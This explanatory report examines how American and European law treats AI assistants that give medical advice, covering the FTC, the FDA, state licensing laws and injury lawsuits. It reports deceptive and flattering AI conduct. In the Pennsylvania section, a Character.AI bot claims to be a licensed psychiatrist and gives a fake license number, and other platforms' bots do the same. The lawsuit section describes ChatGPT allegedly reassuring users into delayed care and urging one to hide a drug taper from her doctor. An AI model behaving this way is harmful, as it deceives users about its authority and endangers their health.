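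In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The case was small and Canadian, but an American court would probably find the argument no more persuasive.

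A seller must have evidence for a claim before making it, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance what the claim will be. Suppose a customer asks whether the memory pills would help her father, who has Alzheimer's disease. A chatbot that tends to give customers the answer they hope for may say yes, and the seller has then made a disease claim without evidence for it. The safest course is to limit the chatbot to claims the seller has already checked and have it decline questions about disease.

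Other companies could be liable too. The FTC has acted against advertising agencies, retailers and infomercial producers that took part in deceptive marketing. A firm that only supplied the underlying model would be harder to hold liable than one that designed the sales conversation.

### Recommendations that someone paid for

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not show them near health topics. These promises are themselves claims, and the FTC could hold OpenAI to them. An advertiser that makes a false health claim in a labeled advertisement is responsible for it, as it would be in a magazine.

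Hidden payments would also be fairly easy to challenge. FTC staff told search engines in 2002 and again in 2013 to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. In 2020 the FTC reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that called its lender rankings objective while selling places in them. Selling a place in an assistant's answer would be much the same, and perhaps worse, since a user may get one recommendation instead of a list.

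Responsibility is less clear when the assistant's company discloses the payment but the health claim is false. The maker of the memory pills paid for the recommendation, but the words "improves memory" came from the model of a company that does not sell pills. The FTC could argue that a company that takes a share of each sale is acting like a retailer. The company could answer that newspapers also earn money from links to products they review, and that their reviews are not advertisements.

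The Supreme Court's closest guidance is *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), about a condom maker's pamphlets on sexual health. The Court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech even though they contained real health information. It relied on three facts together, none of which would have been enough alone: the maker conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements, they mentioned its products, and it had a financial motive. An assistant's recommendation that earns a commission also mentions a product and has a financial motive behind it, but the parties would dispute whether it is an advertisement. No court appears to have decided such a case about health advice from an AI assistant.

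### An answer that nobody paid for

Sellers do not pay for most medical answers from general assistants, and many of the answers do not mention a product, so the 1938 advertising provisions do not obviously apply to them. Even the false claim that a pill improves memory is less like an advertisement when it comes from a company with no stake in the pill.

The FTC's general power over deceptive practices is broader. The best argument for applying it to an assistant's answers is that they are the product, since people subscribe to an assistant, or put up with its advertisements, because its maker has led them to expect reliable answers. The think tank FDD makes the related argument in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for help with medical decisions,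 among other things.

But people also buy books and newspapers for reliable information, and the FTC has long treated the advertising for a publication differently from its contents. In 2004 Kevin Trudeau, who sold health products on television, accepted an order that banned him from making infomercials for most products but let him advertise books if he did not misrepresent their contents. He then made infomercials for a weight-loss book, saying that its method was easy, although it involved a severe diet and hormone injections. A court held him in contempt for the infomercials and ordered him to pay more than $37 million, but the 2004 order did not stop him from publishing the book.

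By the same reasoning, the FTC could punish "doctor-level advice" on ChatGPT's home page much more easily than a wrong answer inside ChatGPT.

### The FTC's theory of steering

The FTC came closer to regulating answers in July 2026 with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which is still a proposal. An executive order from December 2025 had told the agency to explain how the ban on deception applies when state laws require companies to alter what their models produce.

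The proposal assumes that people expect accurate answers because companies market AI as a tool for solving problems. Under that assumption, the law firm Steptoe explains, a company that deliberately steers answers toward another goal is probably deceiving its users unless it clearly tells them. The FTC notes that people trust AI in areas such as health, and cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.

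However, under the proposal, the FTC would not treat errors that come from the limits of the technology as violations by themselves, although a company may violate the law if it misrepresents how often they occur (Arnold & Porter, 2026). If an assistant told someone with ketoacidosis to wait until tomorrow, that error alone would therefore not put its maker in breach.

The theory could still matter for health. A company might train its assistant to keep users talking or to agree with them, which someone with chest pain would not expect. But the theory could also be used against a company that sensibly trains its assistant to recommend a doctor in doubtful cases, even when the model's best guess is that nothing is wrong. The company could say that people who ask medical questions expect some caution, but it might have to defend that view to the FTC. It could also disclose the practice, but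 Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another law firm, points out that a notice in the terms of service would not be enough.

The FTC says in its proposal that complying with a state law is no defense to a charge of deception, and that federal law may override a conflicting state law. Its main example is Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, but a company could try the same argument against a state law that told assistants how to answer medical questions. Courts have not decided whether the FTC is right. The agency voted 2–0 to seek comment on the proposal and appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency reads existing law.

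Critics from different political camps oppose the idea. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), shares the FTC's worry about conflicting state laws but objects to policing what algorithms produce. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller recalls that the FTC refused in 2004 to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman said that under the First Amendment, the public, not the agency, should judge the content of the news.

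The Fox example is a good objection to policing political bias but a weaker one to policing medical advice, because officials can check whether a dose is safe but have no comparable way to check whether a news channel is balanced. Many medical questions fall between those two cases, however, and a power to correct answers about doses could also cover treatments on which doctors disagree.

European law has a similar gap. According to van Kolfschooten and Petročnik's *Emerging shadow health systems* (2026), the EU's ban on unlisted health claims covers only commercial communications, and its general consumer law mainly protects economic interests. They want the EU to treat it as misleading to present personal health answers in a way that suggests they are clinically reliable without adequate validation. Officials could then judge the service as a whole instead of each answer.

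### Is a generated answer speech?

The government can ban misleading commercial speech, but the First Amendment protects much other speech even when it is wrong. An author can publish a book claiming that crystals cure cancer. If an assistant's unpaid answers have the same protection, a state could not forbid them just for being inaccurate.

The ACLU (2026) argues that companies make editorial choices when they decide what their models should produce. OpenAI's published rules, for example, tell its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". The ACLU compares such rules to the moderation policies of social media companies, which the Supreme Court treated as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The ACLU accepts that the government can regulate AI used for conduct, such as screening job applicants or steering a car.

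Users also have an interest in hearing what an assistant can tell them, and that may be the better argument for limiting the law's reach. Someone who can't see a doctor may want to hear about a treatment that officials consider unproven. A company that faced penalties for every mistake might have its assistant refuse to discuss symptoms at all.

On the other hand, it is hard to say whose opinion a generated answer expresses, since nobody at the company chose the words and nobody there may agree with them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company hands its decisions to an AI tool. The Court's reasoning also concerned standards that apply to every user, and it did not address feeds that respond only to how each person behaves online. An AI assistant's answer about a rash depends on both the company's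 standards and what the user typed.

How people use the answer also matters. A blood pressure monitor displays information, but few people would say that the First Amendment protects a wrong reading. Someone who asks an assistant how much painkiller to take may be using it much as they would use the monitor.

Courts have not settled whether an AI assistant's output is protected speech. The ACLU cites federal decisions from California and Hawaii that protected AI-generated political speech, but in those cases people were using AI to express themselves. A case closer to medical advice concerned a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties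 later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her view.

### Adviser or publisher?

Even if an assistant's answer is speech, the government might have more power over it when the assistant acts as a personal adviser. The Supreme Court considered the difference between personal and general advice in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an investment adviser after several criminal convictions, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Court allowed this because the law on advisers was meant for people who adapt their advice to a client, and it exempted genuine publications like his newsletters, which gave every reader the same advice.

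The majority relied on the statute and did not decide the constitutional question. Justice Byron White addressed it in a separate opinion for three justices. He thought the government could license someone who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client. He would have treated advice given without this personal connection as ordinary speech or publishing.

An assistant serves the general public, like a newsletter, but it can also adapt its advice to one person's symptoms and, if the user connects them, medical records, like a personal adviser. But a personal answer alone may not create the relationship White had in mind. In 2015 a federal court in Kentucky protected a newspaper columnist whom the state had accused of practicing psychology without a license after he answered parents' letters about their teenage son. An assistant that follows someone's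 diabetes for months looks more like an adviser than that columnist did.

The Supreme Court's March 31, 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* may make the distinction less useful to regulators than it once seemed. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy intended to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The justices held 8 to 1 that the ban discriminated against her viewpoint, and told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, according to SCOTUSblog. The Court rejected Colorado's argument that it was regulating professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, as Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains.

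Chiles was a personal adviser in White's sense, with a license and individual clients, and she still won. The Oxford Human Rights Hub piece *Chiles v. Salazar* warns that the decision weakens states' power to protect children from harmful treatment. By the decision's logic, a law that let assistants recommend one disputed treatment but not criticize it would be very hard to defend, if courts regard the assistants' answers as speech.

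The ruling covers talk therapy, not surgery or prescriptions, and Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence seems to leave more room for laws that do not favor a viewpoint, according to *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, an analysis in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal. The Free Speech Center notes that the Court still recognizes exceptions such as fraud and defamation. A company could hardly rely on *Chiles* if it knowingly lied about its assistant's accuracy. It would have a much better argument if the assistant gave a sincere-sounding but mistaken answer about a treatment, especially if doctors disagreed about that treatment.

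## Is an assistant that gives medical advice a medical device or an unlicensed doctor?

Advertising law mostly doesn't cover medical answers that nobody pays for, but two other kinds of law do not depend on promotion. The FDA regulates products intended for diagnosing or treating disease as medical devices, and the states ban practicing medicine without a license. Both can apply to the same assistant, and both depend largely on how the product is presented. The FDA has not said whether it considers general AI assistants to be medical devices. Several states have passed their own laws, and Pennsylvania has sued.

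### What the product is for

American law defines medical devices and drugs by the same purposes, except that a device does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. The FDA applies this definition to software too.

Whether an assistant is a medical device therefore depends almost entirely on its intended use. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA can infer that use from more than the company's own statements. Cooley compares two chatbots. One offers generic tips for managing stress, while the other asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis or treatment. The second looks much more like a device, even if its maker denies any medical purpose.

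Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The law also excludes some "decision support" software, which helps health professionals decide what to do. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) lists four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must make its recommendations to health professionals, and must let them check the basis for those recommendations.

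An assistant that advises the public does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion, however good its advice, because its users are not health professionals. A version for doctors might qualify, but not if it interprets X-rays.

The FDA published new guidance on both exclusions on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Its 2022 guidance on decision support had warned of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The agency thought this more likely when software offers one answer instead of a list. According to *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the new version drops that concern. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. Danzis and Dworkin point out that the agency changed only how it plans to enforce the statute, not how it reads it, so a later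 administration could reverse the change. They also note that neither document directly addresses medical chatbots for patients or doctors.

### The structure/function line again

The new wellness guidance followed a dispute over a wristband made by Whoop. The company sold a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day, and it advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights". In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop that the feature was an unauthorized medical device. At the time, the agency considered measuring blood pressure inherently medical because blood pressure is closely linked to hypertension. Whoop replied that it meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle.

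The guidance moved a long way toward Whoop's position. No measurement now rules out wellness status by itself, so a product's status depends on its claims, intended use and risk. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that if companies were not claiming to be "medical grade", the agency should "let the market decide".

The result closely resembles the FDA's rule for supplement labels:

| Step | Supplements | Wellness products |
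|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | A product intended to treat disease or affect the body's functions is a drug | A product with either purpose is a device |
| Exception from Congress | Structure/function claims (1994) | Software for a healthy lifestyle (2016) |
| What the seller may say | The pill helps maintain cholesterol that is already normal | The wristband shows how blood pressure relates to sleep or recovery |
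| What ends the exception | "Lowers cholesterol" | Screening for high blood pressure |
| Indirect references to disease | The name "CarpalHealth" | An alert that calls a reading abnormal |

The wellness rule is stricter in one respect. The guidance requires a wristband that displays blood pressure to have validated readings, whereas nobody has to show the FDA that a pill supports the heart. But Danzis and Dworkin see a difficulty for companies, which may have to prove that their readings are reliable but, under the same guidance, should not claim clinical accuracy.

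The rules for alerts would cause more trouble for an AI assistant. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* explains that a wellness product can tell users that seeing a doctor may be helpful, but it cannot name a disease, call a result abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend a treatment. Suppose a woman with diabetes tells an assistant that she has been vomiting and her blood sugar is very high. Under these rules, the assistant could tell her that seeing a doctor may be helpful, but a good answer would mention diabetic ketoacidosis and tell her to get emergency care.

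The rule therefore rewards vagueness, as the supplement rule does, but vagueness can do more harm here. A shopper who reads "supports heart health" instead of a claim about heart attacks loses little if the pill does nothing anyway, but a user in danger needs to be told the name of the disease and how soon to act. Because users choose the subject, even a wellness assistant will regularly have to choose between a vague answer and a medical one.

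### Where ChatGPT Health falls

OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a way to understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore approaches to wellness. The company said in its announcement that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", wording similar to the disclaimer on a supplement.

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this is not enough. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

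1. The FDA can look beyond a company's advertising to a product's design and its actual use.
2. People will use ChatGPT Health to find out what is wrong with them, partly to avoid the cost of a doctor, and OpenAI knows that they ask such questions.
3. If OpenAI does not build in limits that prevent this, their absence is part of the product's design.
4. One function intended for diagnosis is enough to give the FDA authority, even if other functions only encourage a healthy lifestyle.

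The third step seems the weakest. A medical encyclopedia also does nothing to stop readers from diagnosing themselves, and nobody calls it a device. Martin and Peile could rightly answer that an encyclopedia, unlike the assistant, does not read its user's medical records.

A maker's knowledge of how people use its product may also count for less than they suggest. Under Section 801.4, when the FDA has already authorized a device, the maker's knowledge that doctors use it for something else does not by itself prove a new intended use. This provision does not cover unauthorized consumer products, but it suggests that the FDA would want more evidence than the number of people who ask ChatGPT about symptoms.

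OpenAI has supplied some of that evidence by publishing comparisons of its models with doctors. These comparisons cover missed signs of serious illness, which suggests that OpenAI expects people to rely on ChatGPT to notice them. However, OpenAI would have good reason to run these tests even if it wished nobody asked ChatGPT for medical advice. If regulators treated safety testing as proof of a medical purpose, companies might test less or publish less.

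What a model writes is also evidence of its intended use. In 2025, Gary Weissman and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 3, both general models, could readily be induced in a range of scenarios to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device. This makes a statement such as "not intended for diagnosis" harder to believe when the company could have trained the model to behave differently. It does not make the models devices, because legal status depends on what a product is intended for and not only on what it can do.

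The FDA could probably make a reasonable case that ChatGPT Health is a device. The case would be weaker for ordinary ChatGPT, which people also use to write emails and computer programs. Yet van Kolfschooten and Petročnik point out that the two use the same underlying model. If only ChatGPT Health were a device, ordinary ChatGPT could give users much the same advice about chest pain without needing the FDA's authorization.

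European law gives the company's description more weight. Software falls under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and the EU's highest court has confirmed that the manufacturer's specific intention is decisive. Promotional materials count, so a company that advertises diagnosis can't avoid the regulation by disclaiming it in the manual. But a company that describes its product carefully throughout can stay outside the regulation, even if the product does much the same thing as a regulated one.

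This choice of words also affects which duties apply under the EU's AI Act. The Act generally treats medical AI that falls under the device rules as "high-risk", which adds duties on matters such as data quality and bias. Those duties usually do not apply to a chatbot outside the device rules. Its maker must still ensure that users are told they are dealing with a machine, but need not show that its advice is clinically sound.

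Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose reversing the presumption. If software processes clinical-grade health data and gives personal guidance, the law would presume a medical purpose unless the company showed otherwise. This would keep companies from avoiding regulation through careful wording, and it would apply more easily to ChatGPT Health than to ordinary ChatGPT. When they wrote, in June 2026, ChatGPT Health was not available in the EU, Britain or Switzerland, which they took as a sign that companies expected trouble with regulators there.

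### Is the FDA declining to enforce the law?

Some American legal scholars think the FDA already has the authority it needs and is choosing not to use it. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), Chris Robertson of Boston University said the agency was giving companies "carte blanche". Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois warned that companies might avoid meaningful compliance if the FDA "turns a blind eye". Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah accepts that Congress has excluded some software, but says these exclusions do not apply to autonomous AI. The FDA declined to tell Payne whether it regulates "AI doctor" chatbots.

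Cooley's lawyers also believe that existing law covers chatbots that diagnose or recommend treatment, but they give a less critical explanation for the lack of enforcement, attributing it to timing and limited resources. The FDA does regulate some medical AI, and by May 2026 it had authorized 1,430 AI-enabled devices. In November 2025, when the count was about 1,200, an official said that none were for mental health.

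Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* takes the opposite view, at least about chatbots for mental health. It argues that these products offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises, do not claim to treat any condition, and provide cheap support at all hours while therapists are scarce. Registering a device costs $11,423 a year before a company pays for any studies. The article accepts regulation for Rejoyn and DaylightRx, which their makers explicitly sell as treatments. Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, took a similar position in comments to the FDA, writing that it aims to provide "general wellness" and not to diagnose or treat.

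The article's own evidence seems to weaken that distinction. To show that such chatbots help people, it reports that one called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression by 51%. A company that advertised that figure would be claiming to treat a disease. A chatbot is hard to classify as a wellness product if it relieves depression, but people who cannot find a therapist have less to gain from one that doesn't. Reason makes a stronger case about costs and about products that offer only breathing exercises. Its argument does not easily extend to an assistant that interprets a user's blood tests.

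The scholars seem right that the FDA could act against at least some health chatbots, but that does not mean it must. Martin and Peile write that the FDA "should be obligated" to intervene, but courts rarely impose such an obligation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

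The FDA also has a practical reason to hesitate before calling ChatGPT a medical device. It is illegal to sell a device that needs authorization without getting it, so if the agency found that ChatGPT was such a device, a service that hundreds of millions of people use would be illegal until the agency authorized it. The FDA could announce that it would not enforce the law in the meantime, as it has for some decision-support software, but then calling ChatGPT a device would not have made it any safer.

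### What the FDA is considering

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Generative AI is the kind of AI that composes text or images. The agency stresses that the paper proposes no change of policy and does not address whether its ideas would need new legislation.

It first suggests rating the risk of each function on two scales. One measures how close the software comes to acting on its own. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of this scale. The examples here are invented.

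| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Explains what a ketone test measures |
| Directs the user's action | Tells the user to go to the emergency department |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares a prescription renewal for a doctor to approve |
| Acts autonomously | Renews the prescription with no doctor involved |

The second scale measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Directing a person with a sore throat is less risky than directing a person with chest pain, even though the software does the same kind of thing. Functions for patients may also need stricter controls than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

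The two scales fit a single-purpose product better than an assistant, which can move between the first two levels in one conversation. The first scale may also understate the danger of omissions. An answer that only explains ketones gives no instructions, but if the user already has ketoacidosis, the most dangerous thing about the answer is that it doesn't tell them to get emergency care.

The FDA's approach to testing before sale borrows from how doctors qualify. A medical student passes exams, practices under supervision and faces further checks later. Similarly, a device would first go through "benchmarking", a set of reusable tests of its clinical knowledge, reasoning and safety. "Clinical confirmation" would follow. Developers might test the device on past patients' records, run it in the background of a clinic without influencing care, or try it with actors playing patients. They might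 also have clinicians judge its output or run a study of new patients.

The second stage could reveal problems that appear only when real people use the device. Lenz, who advises device makers, considers the methods reasonable but not very new, since companies already verify and validate their devices. She thinks the paper skips an earlier step, because the FDA does not explain how a company should set the standard for passing a test when the software's answers vary and its behavior may change over time.

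The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. This could suit a product that changes every few months. Lenz is skeptical because the FDA has suggested this before and has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

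Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a further proposal for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily file information about its model with the FDA. A company that builds a device on that model could then, with permission, refer to the file instead of trying to obtain the details itself, but it would still have to show that its finished device works. This would help a small company that builds a diabetes app on somebody else's model, but it would not require the model's developer to seek authorization for its own assistant.

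The paper leaves open the most important question for general assistants. The FDA acknowledges that companies are deploying generative AI for many health purposes, "some or all of which" may fall outside its focus, but does not say which. Covington's lawyers also could not tell how the two scales relate to the three existing risk classes for devices, or how much testing each level of risk would require. They think formal policy may take months or years. The agency published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance on them years later. Comments on the new paper closed on October 19, and the FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance by early December.

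### Practicing medicine without a license

States license doctors and define medicine broadly. Pennsylvania defines it as the art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". Read literally, this could cover a grandmother's advice about a cold, so who needs a license depends largely on what counts as practicing medicine.

Cooley explains that Pennsylvania bans people without a license from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, using a title that implies authority to practice it, or otherwise claiming that authority. Because the last three bans concern how people present themselves, a state can win without proving that the advice was wrong, or even that anyone received treatment. Pennsylvania's law also lets a court stop unlicensed practice without evidence that it injured a particular person.

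A law against falsely claiming to be a doctor avoids the question that troubled Justice Holmes in 1911, because a court can apply it without choosing between medical opinions. But because the law covers only false claims, it doesn't apply to an assistant that gives dangerous advice without ever claiming a title or a license. The state would then have to argue that giving the advice was itself the practice of medicine.

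### The case of "Emilie"

Pennsylvania tested the easier argument on May 1, 2026, when its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users have created more than 18 million characters for other people to talk to. The board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

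The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character, Emilie, brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess if medication might help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." Emilie claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and practiced for seven years. When asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to have a license there and gave an invalid license number. The board asked the court to stop the company from engaging in unlawful practice.

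Character Technologies replied that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. Every chat carries a notice that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. The company also warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer at the firm Manatt, told Payne that the case raises a new question because a user created the character. A court would have to decide how closely a company must police what people make with its product.

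The defense has some merit. Nobody thinks an actor who plays a doctor is practicing medicine, and the investigator's questions invited the character to stay in its role. But a depressed user might ask the same questions to find out whether the offer of an assessment was real, and the reply contradicted the notice on the same screen. Although a user invented Emilie, the company's model composed the false license number. A company can stop its model from claiming a license more easily than it can check every diagnosis, because there is no license for the model to have and any such claim is false.

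*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five platforms besides Character.AI also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when a reporter from the news organization Spotlight PA tested them after the suit. The platforms were Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. The reporter sometimes had to write the description of a doctor first, so ordinary users may not meet such characters by chance. Still, the lawsuit had evidently not led these companies to fix a fault that a few questions could reveal.

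No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's claim by early December. The company has been in bankruptcy in Delaware since October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days after it filed, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer, which included removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before the filing.

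*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, names the winners of the company's auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the brand, apps and models, and plans to keep the platform running. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from asking a court to end illegal conduct. But an order against Character Technologies might not bind the buyer, so Pennsylvania may have to pursue the buyer as well.

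Kentucky sued the same company in January 2026, but under consumer law for harm to children rather than over licensing (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026). Parts of the complaint that became public in October allege that chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves (Oberoi, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). Oberoi could not reproduce this behavior in his own tests, which he ran after the company had added safety measures. Kentucky has to prove more than Pennsylvania does, because it must connect the company's conduct to harm or deception, but its case can cover a chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor.

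### New state laws on titles and therapy

Some legislatures have passed laws applying the rule about titles specifically to AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms, in advertising or in the product itself, that falsely imply that the advice comes from a licensed health professional. Delaware went further in 2026. Its law, Cooley reports, bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", holding a medical license, or practicing medicine.

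The rules on titles are easy to follow and enforce. An official can search for "doctor" in a chatbot's name, and a company can train its model never to claim a license. The rules would also affect many products, since such titles are common among the health chatbots in OpenAI's store. But removing the title does not improve the advice. It may make users more cautious, although research on supplement disclaimers gives little reason to expect a large effect.

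Delaware's ban on practicing medicine could have a much larger effect, depending on how courts read it. If explaining someone's blood test to them counts as practicing medicine, every general assistant breaks Delaware law daily. A court would probably read the ban more narrowly.

Other states have singled out therapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists can use it for tasks such as scheduling. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

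These bans cover what a chatbot does as well as what it calls itself, so a company cannot avoid them by dropping the word "therapist". However, someone has to decide where comforting a user ends and therapy begins. A company that fears a penalty may have its assistant end the conversation when a user mentions depression, and in a place with few therapists that person may have nobody else to ask. The bans could also face a free-speech challenge after *Chiles*, but unlike Colorado's conversion therapy law, they do not favor one viewpoint over another, so they should be easier to defend.

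### Utah's agreements with companies

Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiate agreements that relax certain rules for a company if it accepts conditions. One such agreement covers ElizaChat, a mental health app.

Utah's boldest experiment involves Doctronic, a company that markets an "AI doctor". Since January 2026 its chatbot has been evaluating patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure and renewing their prescriptions. The program covers about 190 drugs. The state's AI office argues that patients often fail to take their medicines as prescribed, and that renewals make up around 80% of prescription activity. A lawyer who spoke to Payne thought the program could help rural patients especially.

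Utah's medical licensing board asked the office in April to stop the program immediately. It argued that every prescription renewal requires clinical judgment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The office refused and said that it had consulted doctors and that a doctor oversees the renewals in the first phase.

The agreement has a clear advantage over a ban or a lawsuit because officials know which drugs the chatbot can renew and can require a doctor to check its work. Pennsylvania, by contrast, learned about Emilie only because an investigator happened to search for "psychiatry". A chatbot limited to 190 drugs is also much easier to supervise than a general assistant that answers questions about any disease. But the board's objection is serious, and only careful records of patient outcomes can show whether the chatbot notices a new side effect as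 often as a doctor would.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Payne that the office's agreements do not affect FDA regulation. Gerke thinks the program very likely violated the federal device law. Another lawyer, Daniel Zinsmaster, said the FDA's position was that the program fell outside its purview. If so, the agency declined to regulate a chatbot near the top of the first risk scale in the paper it published that August.

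## Who is liable when generated medical advice injures someone?

People who believe an AI assistant's medical advice injured them have begun to sue under tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongly caused the injury. They do not have to wait for an agency to act or show that the advice was advertising. But judges have treated dangerous mistakes in books very differently from those in navigation charts, and have not settled which an assistant resembles. No court appears to have ruled on whether a company must pay for harm from a general assistant's medical advice.

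### The suits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he asked ChatGPT in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, and it listed possible causes and advised him to see a healthcare provider. He alleges that it gave this advice less often as the conversations grew longer. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, allegedly diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. When he had dizzy spells, it allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and to consider the problem serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he later mentioned tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours afterwards, on July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. He says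 his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause.

OpenAI responded that it tells people in its terms not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at detecting when someone needs professional care (eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*).

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting the chatbot, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026).

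Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on October 27. Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. She had job interviews coming up and worried that the drug affected her speech. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that is no longer available.

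The drug's label recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so the alleged schedule was not unusually fast. The parents' stronger argument is probably that ChatGPT should not have helped her stop an epilepsy drug without a doctor, let alone advised her to hide it from one. They want damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT's safeguards for medical advice.

### What an injured user must prove

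| Theory | What the user must prove | Main difficulty with medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury | Showing that better advice would have prevented the injury |
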